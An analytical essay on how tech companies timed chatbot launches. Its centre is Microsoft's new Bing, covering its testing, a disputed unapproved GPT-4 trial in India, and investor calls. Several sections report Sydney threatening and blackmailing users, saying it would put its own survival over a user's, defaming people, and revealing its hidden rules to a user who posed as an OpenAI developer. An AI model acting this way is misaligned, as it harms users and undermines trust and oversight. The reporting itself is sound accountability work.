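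Anthropic is harder to explain with LeCun's argument, because the company was small, had no established business to protect and still waited. His phrase "cash-hungry" suggests a partial explanation. Sam Bankman-Fried had invested $500 million in Anthropic through his firm FTX, so the company may not have been especially short of money in the summer of 2022. FTX collapsed that November, and Claude launched four months later. But Anthropic attributed the timing to ChatGPT and other public systems, which had narrowed Claude's lead. OpenAI and Anthropic were both startups with little to lose in search or social media, so their positions in those markets cannot explain why OpenAI launched and Anthropic waited.

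### Labels, audiences and missions

ChatGPT and Galactica both carried warnings, so warnings do not explain why only ChatGPT survived. Galactica's was arguably more prominent, since it appeared with every answer. The companies differed more in what they invited people to do. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as something to test and asked users to report its mistakes. Meta offered Galactica as a tool for writing scientific papers, then warned that the contents might be false. Pineau told VentureBeat that Galactica was a research project and that people had "suddenly" come to expect a product, but LeCun's launch-day tweet had encouraged that expectation.

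The audience also mattered. Scientists could check Galactica's answers against their own work, as Black did, and false citations are especially damaging in a field that depends on accurate ones. Someone who asked ChatGPT for songwriting tips had much less to verify. ChatGPT was not necessarily more accurate. Pineau said that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training, though she gave no figures. The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) warned that withdrawing Galactica might achieve little, because researchers could turn to general-purpose models that were even less accurate. ChatGPT became available to them within two weeks.

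Taylor seems too pessimistic in doubting that a better model, or training on human ratings, would have saved Galactica. OpenAI said such training substantially reduced harmful and untruthful answers. It would not have made Galactica's references reliable, but it could have reduced the offensive text, which included some of the most damaging examples.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's choices are easier to explain by what each believed a release would do. Both said they wanted AI to be safe. OpenAI believed that releasing systems step by step would reveal problems it could not find alone, and said that lessons from earlier releases had made ChatGPT less harmful. Anthropic also believed in learning from experiments, but thought it could run them privately, without showing competitors how good its model was. OpenAI's belief suited a company that wanted users, but Anthropic gave up an early lead by acting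 on its view. Once ChatGPT was out, Anthropic had much less to gain by keeping Claude private. It launched Claude in the same month that Google opened Bard to the public, although the two companies had waited for different reasons.

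## Microsoft decides to launch the new Bing

In the summer of 2022, OpenAI showed Microsoft the model it would later call GPT-4. Microsoft's search team thought it was much better at summarizing, conversing and writing than GPT-3.5, which would soon power ChatGPT, and began working out how to build the new model into Bing. OpenAI finished the first stage of training, predicting text, in August. It then spent about six months training the model further with human feedback, and released GPT-4 in March 2023. Microsoft opened its limited preview of the new Bing on 7 February, five weeks before GPT-4's release.

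Microsoft had started on the new Bing before ChatGPT showed how many people wanted a chatbot. OpenAI gave Microsoft only a few weeks' notice of ChatGPT, and some Microsoft executives were uneasy about it, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Dixit summarized in *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* (2023). Even so, Microsoft had about half a year to study OpenAI's new model and decide when to let the public use it.

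### Fear of falling behind

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had worried about Google's lead in AI since at least 2019, when he sent Nadella and Bill Gates a four-page email about OpenAI. The email became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Confino reported in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (2024) that Scott admitted he had been "highly dismissive" of his rivals' early AI work. He changed his mind when Google built language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. Microsoft had needed about six months to train one model because its computing infrastructure was inadequate, and Scott thought the company was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella copied in Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, and replied that this was "why I want us to do this".

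Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that year and quietly added $2 billion in 2021, according to *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now* (Mollman, 2023). But the unredacted parts of Scott's email are about training models and do not mention Bing's small share of search. They help explain how Microsoft got early access to GPT-4, but not why it wanted the public to use the model by February 2023.

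At the launch, Nadella told the audience, "A race starts today," and promised that Microsoft would "move fast", as quoted in Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*. He named Google as the company to beat and readily pointed out that it had much more to lose than Microsoft.

OpenAI also stood to gain from the launch. Altman told Stratechery that in return for letting Microsoft sell its technology widely, OpenAI wanted data from people using the products, and more computers. He had once imagined handing over a finished model and never thinking about it again, but the companies had ended up working together at every step. If Microsoft needed a slightly different model from the one OpenAI had in mind, OpenAI tried to provide it. Scott said Microsoft had stopped some of its own AI projects to concentrate its people and computers. Altman called the companies'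 dependence on each other "a little bit scary". Because Microsoft had committed so much to one supplier, it had reasons beyond search to show results quickly.

### What Microsoft learned from Tay

Microsoft had already failed publicly with one chatbot, Tay. It launched Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and took it down within a day, after users got it to post racist and sexist messages. In a podcast interview three days after the Bing launch, Scott said Microsoft's reaction to Tay had been that it needed to get serious about safety and ethics, not that "we should never do this again".

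Scott also thought this had made the new Bing easier to launch. When OpenAI's model arrived, he said, there was less resistance inside Microsoft than one might imagine, because the staff responsible for safety knew what they had to do to "launch it with confidence". This plausibly explains how a company can become more willing to release a risky product after a disaster. Safety reviews had kept Google from releasing LaMDA, whereas having a review process seems to have reassured people at Microsoft that they could manage a launch.

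In an October update for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described how it had tested the new Bing. Its specialists first worked with OpenAI to red-team the model, which means deliberately attacking it to find out how it fails. Experts from several fields then ran many rounds of attacks on the Bing chatbot itself before the limited preview. Other testers behaved like ordinary users to find problems that might come up without anyone trying to cause them.

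Red-teaming can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. Microsoft therefore also built partly automated tests to measure how often the chatbot produced harmful content, made claims that its sources did not support, or let users talk it out of its rules. It reran them whenever the product changed. For the failures that remained, it relied on several safeguards:

- filters that could stop harmful text from reaching the user
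- hidden instructions telling the model how to behave
- links to sources, so that users would not trust unsupported answers too readily
- a gradual release, so that Microsoft could fix problems before more people had access

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote around the time of the launch that much of this work was "without precedent", according to Semafor. Outsiders have little evidence with which to judge that claim, though it may well be true. Microsoft's account of the Bing tests includes no failure rates, whereas Google published the share of LaMDA's replies that raters considered safe. Microsoft also wrote its account eight months after the launch, and some of the safeguards it lists were added after the launch, such as the limit on conversation length introduced on 17 February.

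Tay may also have been a poor guide to what would go wrong with the new chatbot. Tay copied the people who talked to it, so the obvious precaution was to prepare for malicious users. But the new chatbot could become hostile toward someone who had merely disagreed with it. Microsoft's testers looked at ordinary use, but they either missed this behavior or did not consider it serious enough to delay the launch.

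### Complaints from India

On 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before the launch, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had become rude when Gupta compared it with a robot. When Gupta threatened to report it, Sydney replied that no one would listen and that "you are irrelevant and doomed". Gupta then mentioned sharing screenshots, which Sydney called "a futile and desperate attempt", according to Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*.

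Gupta had also shown Sydney a tweet by Elon Musk about buying Twitter. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird*, Sydney insisted that the tweet was a hoax, probably because its training data predated the purchase. It then gave reasons why someone would have forged the tweet.

A second user, who had access to the chatbot from December to early January, posted a long string of its assertions, beginning with "You are wrong, and I am right." Another wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or "fix it completely". The Microsoft representative answering questions on the forum did not seem to recognize the product, and asked whether the post was about Bing.

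Hardly anyone outside the forum noticed Gupta's post until February, when Ben Schmidt of the data company Nomic found it. By then Sydney was famous for similar outbursts. Fortune could not confirm that the quoted replies were authentic, but a hoaxer would have had to guess both the code name and the kind of abuse that American users would encounter three months later.

Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which it had begun testing in India in late 2020. A spokesperson said that what the company learned there had helped with the new Bing. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Semafor reported that he then conceded his team had missed some complaints.

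A few forum posts weaken one of Microsoft's later defenses. After Sydney's conversation with The New York Times, Scott said that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but Microsoft had been testing the chatbot on real users in India for two years, and one of them had found the problem and reported it to Microsoft. The posts don't show how often Sydney insulted people, since Microsoft has not said how many conversations the chatbot had in India.

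### GPT-4 and the Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that decided whether a new model was safe to release. The two companies set up its procedures in 2021 and agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review before a model's first release. Staff gave the board a detailed record to review, covering the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. Microsoft then separately reviewed the product that used the model. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 had gone through the board's process, but did not say when.

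In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, became the first person to publicly allege that Microsoft had bypassed the board. He was one of a group of current and former employees who, in a New York Times article, accused OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* discussed the article. Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, told the newspaper that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4.

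Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, described the episode in a 2025 book about OpenAI. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the unapproved test. He did tell them in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

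In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in The New Yorker, based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), they reported that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test but that Microsoft ran it anyway. Tasha McCauley, another OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

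Microsoft first denied the central allegation, that it had tested GPT-4 through Bing in India, but later confirmed it. Madhyamam dates the confirmation to after the New Yorker investigation, almost two years after Shaw's denial. That date rests on a single second-hand report, and Microsoft may have confirmed the testing earlier.

Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, repeated the allegation under oath on 7 May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026) reports her testimony that Microsoft had deployed the model in India before the board evaluated it. She was concerned that the companies needed "to set strong precedents" while the stakes were still low, according to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*. Campbell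 did not think the model itself had been very dangerous.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in the same case that Altman had once wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, 2026). If that is right, OpenAI, like Microsoft, treated reviews as optional. The jury rejected Musk's suit later that month (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). But the suit concerned OpenAI's move away from its original nonprofit form, so the verdict did not settle what had happened in India.

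The witnesses all came from OpenAI, and several had fallen out with its leadership. None had inside knowledge of why Microsoft went ahead. A team may have deliberately avoided the review, or it may not have counted a small test as a release. The second explanation is plausible because Microsoft routinely tests changes to its search engine on some of its users. But it is a weak excuse, because people in India were talking to the model whatever Microsoft called it.

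Microsoft enforced its rules more firmly in at least one case in 2024. That April, its researchers in Beijing published a model and said they had "accidentally missed" the required safety test. Microsoft removed the model within hours, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*.

It remains unclear which model told Gupta that he or she was doomed. Microsoft's 2023 statement about "earlier models" could be accurate if the company had tested older systems since 2020 and added GPT-4 in 2022, but it would then have left out the most important part, GPT-4. Microsoft had direct evidence of how its new product could behave if GPT-4 wrote the reply, and less direct evidence if an older model did, since that chatbot had the same name and behaved very similarly.

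### OpenAI's warning

In June 2023, the Journal reported that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft early that year about rushing OpenAI's technology into Bing without training it more, citing unnamed people familiar with the companies' relationship. The warning concerned "inaccurate or bizarre" responses, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*.

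This is stronger evidence than the forum posts, because it came from the model's developer and included a remedy. OpenAI was still training GPT-4 with human feedback at the time, and Microsoft could have waited for the result. Launching alongside GPT-4 would have delayed the new Bing by about five weeks.

There are reasons to be cautious about this story. ChatGPT and Bing were competing for the same users, so OpenAI had something to gain from a later Bing launch. By June, when Sydney's behavior was well known, people at OpenAI also had an interest in appearing to have been right. Altman expressed no doubts about the launch when he appeared with Scott after the event, and said the two companies agreed on "responsible deployment". But it would have been hard for him to criticize the product in public while sitting next to the chief technology officer of OpenAI's largest investor.

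### Things that can be fixed later

Sam Schillace, a deputy chief technology officer at Microsoft, made a general case for speed in *Fast versus Right*, an undated essay that does not mention Bing. He argued that in a period of rapid change, the first company to offer a new kind of product often wins simply because it started first, sometimes by only weeks. At such a moment, he wrote, it was an "absolutely fatal error" to fret about "things that can be fixed later, if that causes problems that can't". He reasoned that a company could fix small technical flaws later, but could not go back and win the users and developers who had already gathered around a competitor.

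With the last clause, Schillace was asking people to compare two kinds of mistake and avoid the permanent one, rather than telling them to ignore any fault they could repair after launch. A company could use the same test to justify waiting if it thought a launch might do permanent damage.

But the essay's examples all favor speed. The problem it treats as fixable is a minor detail of syntax, while the permanent one is a competitor's momentum. A chatbot that insults people fits neither very well. Microsoft could not withdraw the screenshots. It could and did change the software, though Dixit wrote that it took months of work before people could again have long conversations without outbursts. Schillace also had in mind businesses where each new user or developer makes a product more valuable to the others. The case for being first is weaker in search, where someone who tries Bing can go back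 to Google in seconds.

Nadella had sounded more cautious in May 2021, when he spoke to Axios about security and AI ethics in general. In *Why Satya Nadella isn't moving fast and breaking things*, he said a technology company could not say "I'll scale this and then worry about the unintended consequences". He said society would not accept that approach and regulation would eventually catch up.

Microsoft could argue that the limited preview met Nadella's 2021 standard of worrying about the consequences before scaling, since a waiting list gives a company time to respond. However, it planned to admit millions of people within weeks, and it let those who installed the Bing app move up the list. That left little time to fix a problem that might take months. Nadella's standard would have required Microsoft to learn from the preview before expanding it, even if Google caught up in the meantime.

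### A known risk or a misjudgment?

The Decoder argued that Microsoft knew about the chatbot's flaws and launched it anyway, because it had almost nothing to lose in search and a lot to gain. Microsoft clearly did know that the chatbot could make factual errors. Scott said publicly that Bing would probably make mistakes, and within a day of the launch it had attributed to Stratechery's author, Ben Thompson, an entire paragraph he had not written. Microsoft was willing to accept such errors to launch a new kind of search engine.

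It is less clear that Microsoft's leaders expected the hostility. Parakhin had good reason to deny knowing about it, but he probably believed his claim of "literally zero" complaints, because anyone could disprove it by finding the complaints on Microsoft's own website. Microsoft also launched without a limit on the length of conversations, then imposed one ten days later. Such a limit is simple to add, so Microsoft would probably have started with one if it had expected long conversations to turn hostile.

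Still, Microsoft was partly responsible for its own ignorance. It tested Sydney on the public in India but had no reliable way to get complaints from the support forum to the people building the product. It also tested GPT-4 there without the review that might have prompted someone to look for those complaints. And if the Journal's sources were right, OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the model might behave bizarrely, and Microsoft chose not to wait for more training. Its executives may not have known that Bing would threaten people, but they had been told enough to suspect that it could do something like that.

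## Sydney's behaviour and Microsoft's response

On 12 February 2023, five days into the limited preview, a Reddit user asked the new Bing where the second *Avatar* film was showing. The film had been in cinemas since December, but Bing replied that it was not out yet because the date was 12 February 2023, "which is before December 16, 2022" (Fortune, 2023). When the user pointed out the contradiction, Bing insisted that the year was 2022. It suggested that the user's phone had a virus and told the user, "You have not been a good user." According to Willison's *Bing* (2023), it ended by offering a button for the user to admit being wrong and apologize. Screenshots spread on Twitter the next day.

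The quarrel began with an ordinary factual error. The model's knowledge ended sometime in 2021, before the film came out, and probably outweighed the date it had just given. Every later reply had to fit a conversation in which Bing had already insisted that it was right.

### Threats and a declaration of love

Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, told Bing that he was a developer at OpenAI and asked it to print its hidden instructions. It produced a list of rules for a chatbot called Sydney, and he posted them on Twitter. Other people got almost the same list by other methods, so Bing had probably not made it up. Parakhin said, however, that the leaked versions were incomplete.

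Five days later, von Hagen asked Bing for its honest opinion of him, TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* reported. In the version Willison copied out on 15 February, Bing searched the web, found von Hagen's tweets about the rules and called him a potential threat to its "integrity and safety". It added that its rules were more important than not harming him, that it would not harm him "unless you harm me first", and that it would report him to the authorities if he hacked it again. According to Tangermann's *Microsoft's Bing AI Now Threatening Users Who Provoke It*, Bing also told him it would probably choose its own survival over his.

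Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, had seen such screenshots and wanted to test the chatbot's limits. He talked to it for two hours on the evening of 14 February, and the transcript ran to about 10,000 words, he told The Ringer's *Bing Chatbot Gone Wild* (2023). He asked about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of their personality that people hide. Sydney described fantasies of hacking computers and spreading misinformation. It then said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife, he wrote in The New York Times' *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*. The newspaper published the transcript on 16 February.

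Other users reported similar outbursts. Bing complained to O'Brien, the Associated Press reporter who had covered the launch, about news coverage of its mistakes, called him short and ugly, and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin (GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023)). Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, recorded his screen as Bing told him, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you." The messages then disappeared, probably because a filter caught them after Lazar had read them.

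Much of this evidence consists of screenshots. The Washington Post's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* noted that the newspaper could not independently verify those it described. Willison thought the screenshots were genuine because they closely resembled one another. They are also consistent with Microsoft's account of what was going wrong.

### Long conversations and borrowed tone

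Microsoft explained the behaviour on 15 February in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the preview's first week. It said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or give replies that were unhelpful or not in the intended tone. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and it sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft added that this took "a lot of prompting", so most people would not run into it.

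Parakhin described the confusion more precisely on Twitter. Bing's software tags each part of a conversation as coming from the user or the chatbot, and he said a fault in this tagging caused the model to mix up who had said what. The model then continued the pattern of the conversation, so an argument was most likely to lead to more argument. Later in February he announced a new tagging system and told users to expect "significant Bing Chat interaction improvements", according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023). Willison suggested that a long conversation may also have pushed Bing's hidden instructions out of range, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once.

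Length explains Roose's conversation well but the others less well. To judge by Willison's extracts, Bing was already accusing the *Avatar* user of wasting its time before the fifteenth question. Von Hagen seems to have received his threat in reply to an opening message, since he began by introducing himself. In his case, web search probably contributed more to the threat than length did. Bing added his tweets to the text it was continuing, so the model was in effect writing the next scene of a story about a program and the man who had hacked it, much as LaMDA had played the planet Pluto.

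Imitation of the user also explains only part of the behavior. McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, compared Roose's conversation to improvised theater in which the chatbot followed the columnist's lead. Roose's questions about a shadow self did invite dark answers. But when Sydney professed its love, he tried to change the subject, and Sydney kept returning to it. The *Avatar* user stayed fairly polite and at one point assured Bing of having "had a good intention towards you at all times", but Bing replied that it did not believe this. The model was also continuing its own earlier messages, so a few hostile or lovesick messages probably made further ones more likely.

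### Did Microsoft skip human-feedback training?

ChatGPT rarely behaved like this, although it came from the same developer. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of language models, wrote in Communications of the ACM that it was puzzling that Bing "went off the rails really fast" when ChatGPT, a closely related system, mostly misbehaved when people tricked it.

Willison guessed on 15 February that Microsoft had skipped the reinforcement learning from human feedback that OpenAI had used on ChatGPT. Based on the leaked rules, he thought Microsoft had tried to control a new model mainly by writing instructions for it.

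Considerable evidence supports at least a weaker version of this claim, that Bing's model had received less of the training. In April, Microsoft (2023) confirmed in a guide to the new Bing that it had worked with GPT-4 for months before the public release. OpenAI was still training the model then, so Microsoft must have built Bing on an unfinished version, which OpenAI had reportedly warned it about. Dave Willner, then OpenAI's head of trust and safety, later recalled that GPT-4 at first "had a tendency to be a bit of a mirror", and could encourage a user who was thinking about self-harm. Human ratings helped OpenAI reduce such behavior. The Verge also reported that early versions of Sydney had far less personality until late 2022, after OpenAI had shared its new model.

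It is harder to show that Bing's model had no training on human ratings at all. Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's engineering work on responsible AI, described the preparations without mentioning such ratings. Microsoft had the model play a hostile user in thousands of simulated conversations, then used it to label the results. But she said Microsoft and OpenAI were also improving the model through "fine-tuning", a broad term that can include training on ratings.

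There is also direct evidence on the other side. A journalist who interviewed Microsoft executives later in 2023 reported that hundreds of workers had compared pairs of answers from the company's version of GPT-4, which is the disputed method. He does not make clear whether they did so before February. On 1 March, Parakhin tweeted that Bing's new settings used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", using the method's usual abbreviation, RLHF. Some people took this as a sign that Microsoft had only just added the training, but some of the work had probably begun earlier, at Microsoft or at OpenAI, because two weeks is very little time to collect ratings and train several models on them.

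Bing may also have behaved worse than ChatGPT for other reasons. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wrote in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* that he was surprised at how bad the fine-tuning appeared to be. He suggested that such failures may be harder to train out of larger models. The leaked rules also told Sydney to be "interesting, entertaining and engaging". And ChatGPT could not search the web at the time, so it could not retrieve news stories about its own misconduct. Microsoft most likely launched a model with some human-feedback training, but too little, and exposed it to situations that ChatGPT never faced.

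### Five turns, then fifteen

In the first-week post, Microsoft treated the problem as something to learn from. It thanked users for testing the chatbot's limits, including in "a few 2 hour chat sessions", and said it might add a tool for starting a conversation over. On 16 February, the day Roose's transcript appeared, it released an update meant to improve long conversations.

The next day, in a second post titled *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft announced a cap of 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to clear the conversation and start again. Bing also began refusing to talk about itself. When a Bloomberg reporter asked whether she could call it Sydney, it answered, "This conversation is over. Goodbye," according to Gizmodo. The threat to von Hagen seems to have come in reply to his first message. If so,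 the cap would not have prevented it, but Bing's refusal to talk about itself might have.

Microsoft began to loosen the cap within four days:

| From | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 13 March | 15 | 150 |

In its 21 February post, *The new Bing and Edge*, Microsoft attributed the cap to a handful of cases and said that internal testing would not typically find such long conversations. (A user in India had complained of similar insults after a much earlier test.) Many users wanted longer conversations back. Parakhin said these would need an extra run of the model to detect when the user had changed the subject, which would use computing power and lengthen the waiting list. Even apart from safety, Microsoft therefore had to choose between longer conversations and more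 users.

Microsoft also changed the chatbot itself. In early March, it introduced a choice of "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative" answers, and said it had changed behaviors that made replies "appear defensive or adversarial". Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023) quotes Yusuf Mehdi, the executive who announced the March increases in the turn limit, as crediting "steady progress with quality of experience", but he gave no failure rates. Neowin's *Bing Chat daily turn limits expand to 150* (2023) reports that by 13 March people could again ask 15 questions in a row, the length at which Microsoft had said the trouble began.

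Microsoft never withdrew the chatbot. On 22 February, five days after imposing the cap, it added the new Bing to its phone apps and announced plans to add it to Skype, though people still had to join a waiting list. The Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune, described the phone launch as a way to gain an advantage over Google. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had told The Washington Post the week before that releasing Bing so quickly was irresponsible, and that releasing it to everyone without fixing the problems would be "far worse".

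Tay had lasted less than a day and the Galactica demo two days. Microsoft had more reason to keep Bing running, because it was trying to take search users from Google. It also had an easier remedy, because most people used Bing for short questions and Microsoft could cut off long conversations while still offering them most of what they wanted. Galactica invented references when people used it for its main purpose, so Meta could not have solved the problem by limiting how much they typed.

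### What the 71% approval figure leaves out

Microsoft's main evidence that people liked the new Bing was that 71% had given its answers a "thumbs up" in the first week. The figure does not show how bad the other answers were, since a thumbs down for a dull summary would count the same as one for a threat. Microsoft did not say how many people had rated answers or how ordinary search results would have scored. The raters had also joined a waiting list for the product, so they were probably more enthusiastic than most people.

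Approval does not measure accuracy either. In the launch demonstration, Bing summarized the clothing company Gap's financial results and compared them with those of a competitor, Lululemon. Dmitri Brereton later checked the figures and found that Bing had invented many of them. For instance, it gave Lululemon's earnings as $1.65 per share when they were $2.00. If Microsoft's staff did not catch these errors before showing them to the press, ordinary users could easily have approved of wrong answers.

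Microsoft also gave figures to show that trouble was rare. A spokesman said that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages, and Microsoft said in the post announcing the cap that about 1% had 50 or more. But more than a million people had tried the chatbot by 22 February, so even at one conversation each, over 10,000 conversations would have been that long. Most of these may have been harmless, but there were more than enough for rare failures to occur.

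### Harm and embarrassment

Bing had no means of carrying out its threats. It could search the web and write text, but it could not hack anyone's computer or call the police. No evidence supported its claim to The Verge that it had spied on Microsoft employees through their webcams. Von Hagen told TIME that he did not feel personally at risk, but he was "scared in the long term" about what more capable systems might do.

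Some of the harm was real, if modest. Roose was unsettled, and O'Brien was shocked by the abuse even though he knew the program had no feelings. Bing made false statements about real people. When a Twitter user gave it a link to Willison's article, it replied that Willison had made up the conversation in it. Narayanan said Bing sometimes defamed people, often left users "deeply emotionally disturbed" and sometimes suggested that they harm others. He did not say how often these things happened. The best-known cases involve distress and false statements rather than physical injury or lost money.

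The published conversations are a poor guide to what happened to other users. The people who published them were mostly journalists, researchers and technology enthusiasts, who understood the technology and had often set out to provoke the chatbot. Someone lonely or in crisis would have been more vulnerable to a chatbot that professed love or mirrored dark thoughts, and much less likely to post the conversation on Twitter. Microsoft could have looked for such cases in its own records, but the figures it released covered only user approval and conversation length and did not measure distress.

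Sydney's behaviour embarrassed Microsoft. A year later, in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, Roose recalled wall-to-wall news coverage and mentions in congressional hearings. He thought Microsoft had been right to rein Sydney in, for the public's sake as well as its own, but regretted that other companies had responded by making their chatbots so bland.

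## What the companies told investors about share, margin and trust

Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, held a total of five calls with investors between January and April 2023 in which executives discussed AI and search. Four were ordinary earnings calls, where a company presents its quarterly results and takes questions from financial analysts. Microsoft arranged the other one specially for the afternoon of 7 February, a few hours after it unveiled the new Bing. Shareholders can sue over false statements, so the revenue figures from these calls are fairly reliable. The forecasts are much less so, because executives use the calls to make their company's shares attractive.

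### Microsoft's three calls

On 24 January, two weeks before the launch, Nadella mentioned Bing in only one sentence of his opening remarks to investors, saying that it was still gaining share in the United States. In the transcript from Microsoft (2023), Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley asks when OpenAI's technology might start to benefit Bing or the company's office software. Nadella replies that AI is the next "platform wave" and will reach every layer of Microsoft's technology, but he gives no date. He had no reason to warn Google. Revenue in the division containing Windows, Xbox and Bing had fallen 19% in a year, and its operating income 47%, which gave him reason to want a new source of growth.

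Two weeks later, Microsoft discussed search at length in its *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call* (2023). The call featured Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, and Phil Ockenden, who ran the finances of the Windows, devices and search businesses. Hood addressed safety only briefly. She said Microsoft was committed to ethical principles, urged listeners to read Brad Smith's recent blog post on responsible AI, and turned to the reasons for investing. Five analysts then asked about computing costs, advertisers, competitors and which products would make money. None asked whether the chatbot might say something false or hostile, so Hood never had to explain how many such answers Microsoft would accept.

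Her best-known remark came in reply to Mark Murphy of JPMorgan, who asked how Microsoft would keep its advantage once competitors responded. Hood said that being "a smaller share player" let the company innovate quickly, experiment, and learn with its users. Her answer to this question about competition focused on speed. It comes close to saying that a small market share made Microsoft more willing to take risks, but she did not say that Bing could tolerate more mistakes than Google, even though experimenting on the public was bound to produce some.

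By the April earnings call, Microsoft had dealt with Sydney's threats and was loosening its limits on conversations. Nadella said he was "very encouraged by user feedback", and reported that Bing had more than 100 million daily users and that daily installations of its phone app had quadrupled since the launch (Microsoft (2023)). The 100 million included everyone who used Bing, whether or not they talked to the chatbot. He also listed the ability to set the chatbot's tone among Bing's innovative features, though Microsoft had introduced it in March while trying to make Bing's replies less adversarial.

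Asked about profit margins, Nadella said investors should expect Microsoft's AI products to bring gains in share and usage first, then in gross margin, and last in operating income. Gross margin is the portion of revenue left after the direct cost of providing a product.

### Alphabet's two calls

On 2 February, four days before Google announced Bard, Pichai told investors that people would be able to use LaMDA directly in the coming weeks and months, according to Alphabet's *2022 Q4 Earnings Call* (2023). Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked how Google could release such products without "sacrificing quality or trust". Pichai said that Google would be careful, launching some of them as experiments or test versions and "slowly scaling up from there".

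In the same answer, Pichai said that the market was ready and that Google needed to be "iterating in public". Nadella had a similar view of learning from users, so the two chief executives disagreed more about how fast to experiment on the public than about whether to do it. Pichai also said that the cost of running the models would have to fall. A slow release would limit both wrong answers and computing costs, and he did not say which mattered more.

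Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs then asked how Pichai weighed the opportunity in AI against upsetting the way Google's existing products made money, or "being disruptive to yourself". Google's critics thought it was avoiding this problem. Pichai said that earlier language models had improved search results and that Google could now serve new kinds of query, but he did not say what would happen to the advertising.

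On 25 April, five weeks after Google opened Bard's waiting list, Sundar Pichai promised to add generative AI to search in a "thoughtful and deliberate way". Google would test as it went, he said, "because we know that billions of people trust Google" (Alphabet, *2023 Q1 Earnings Call*, 2023). Google described Bard as a "complementary product" to search. It could therefore let people try a chatbot without adding the chatbot's answers or costs to the results page that earned the money.

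Analysts were now asking harder questions about that money. Anmuth, who had asked about trust in February, asked what it would cost to run search on language models. Ross Sandler of Barclays asked whether Microsoft's ambitions would make Google's distribution deals more expensive. Justin Post of Bank of America pointed out that people who got answers faster might make fewer searches and leave less room for ads. Pichai told him that people looking for something to buy find ads useful and want a choice, even where Google summarizes the results. This is a sensible argument for purchases like car insurance, where people still need a seller after reading a summary. But he gave no figures for how many ads would remain. Search revenue for the quarter rose 2% to $40.4 billion, but it came from a results page that Google had not yet changed.

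### What a point of share was worth

On the February call, Hood estimated that companies had spent more than $500 billion on digital advertising in 2022, about 40% of it on search. Ockenden's value for a point of market share follows directly:

1% × 40% × $500 billion = $2 billion a year.

Microsoft had earned $11 billion from search the previous year, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft targets Google’s search dominance with AI-powered Bing*, a reprint of a Financial Times article. One extra point would therefore have raised its search revenue by about 18%. If the whole point came from Google, it would have cost Google just over 1% of its own search revenue, which was $162.5 billion in 2022. (The $2 billion is revenue rather than profit, and it assumes that the searches Microsoft won would be as valuable to advertisers as the average one.)

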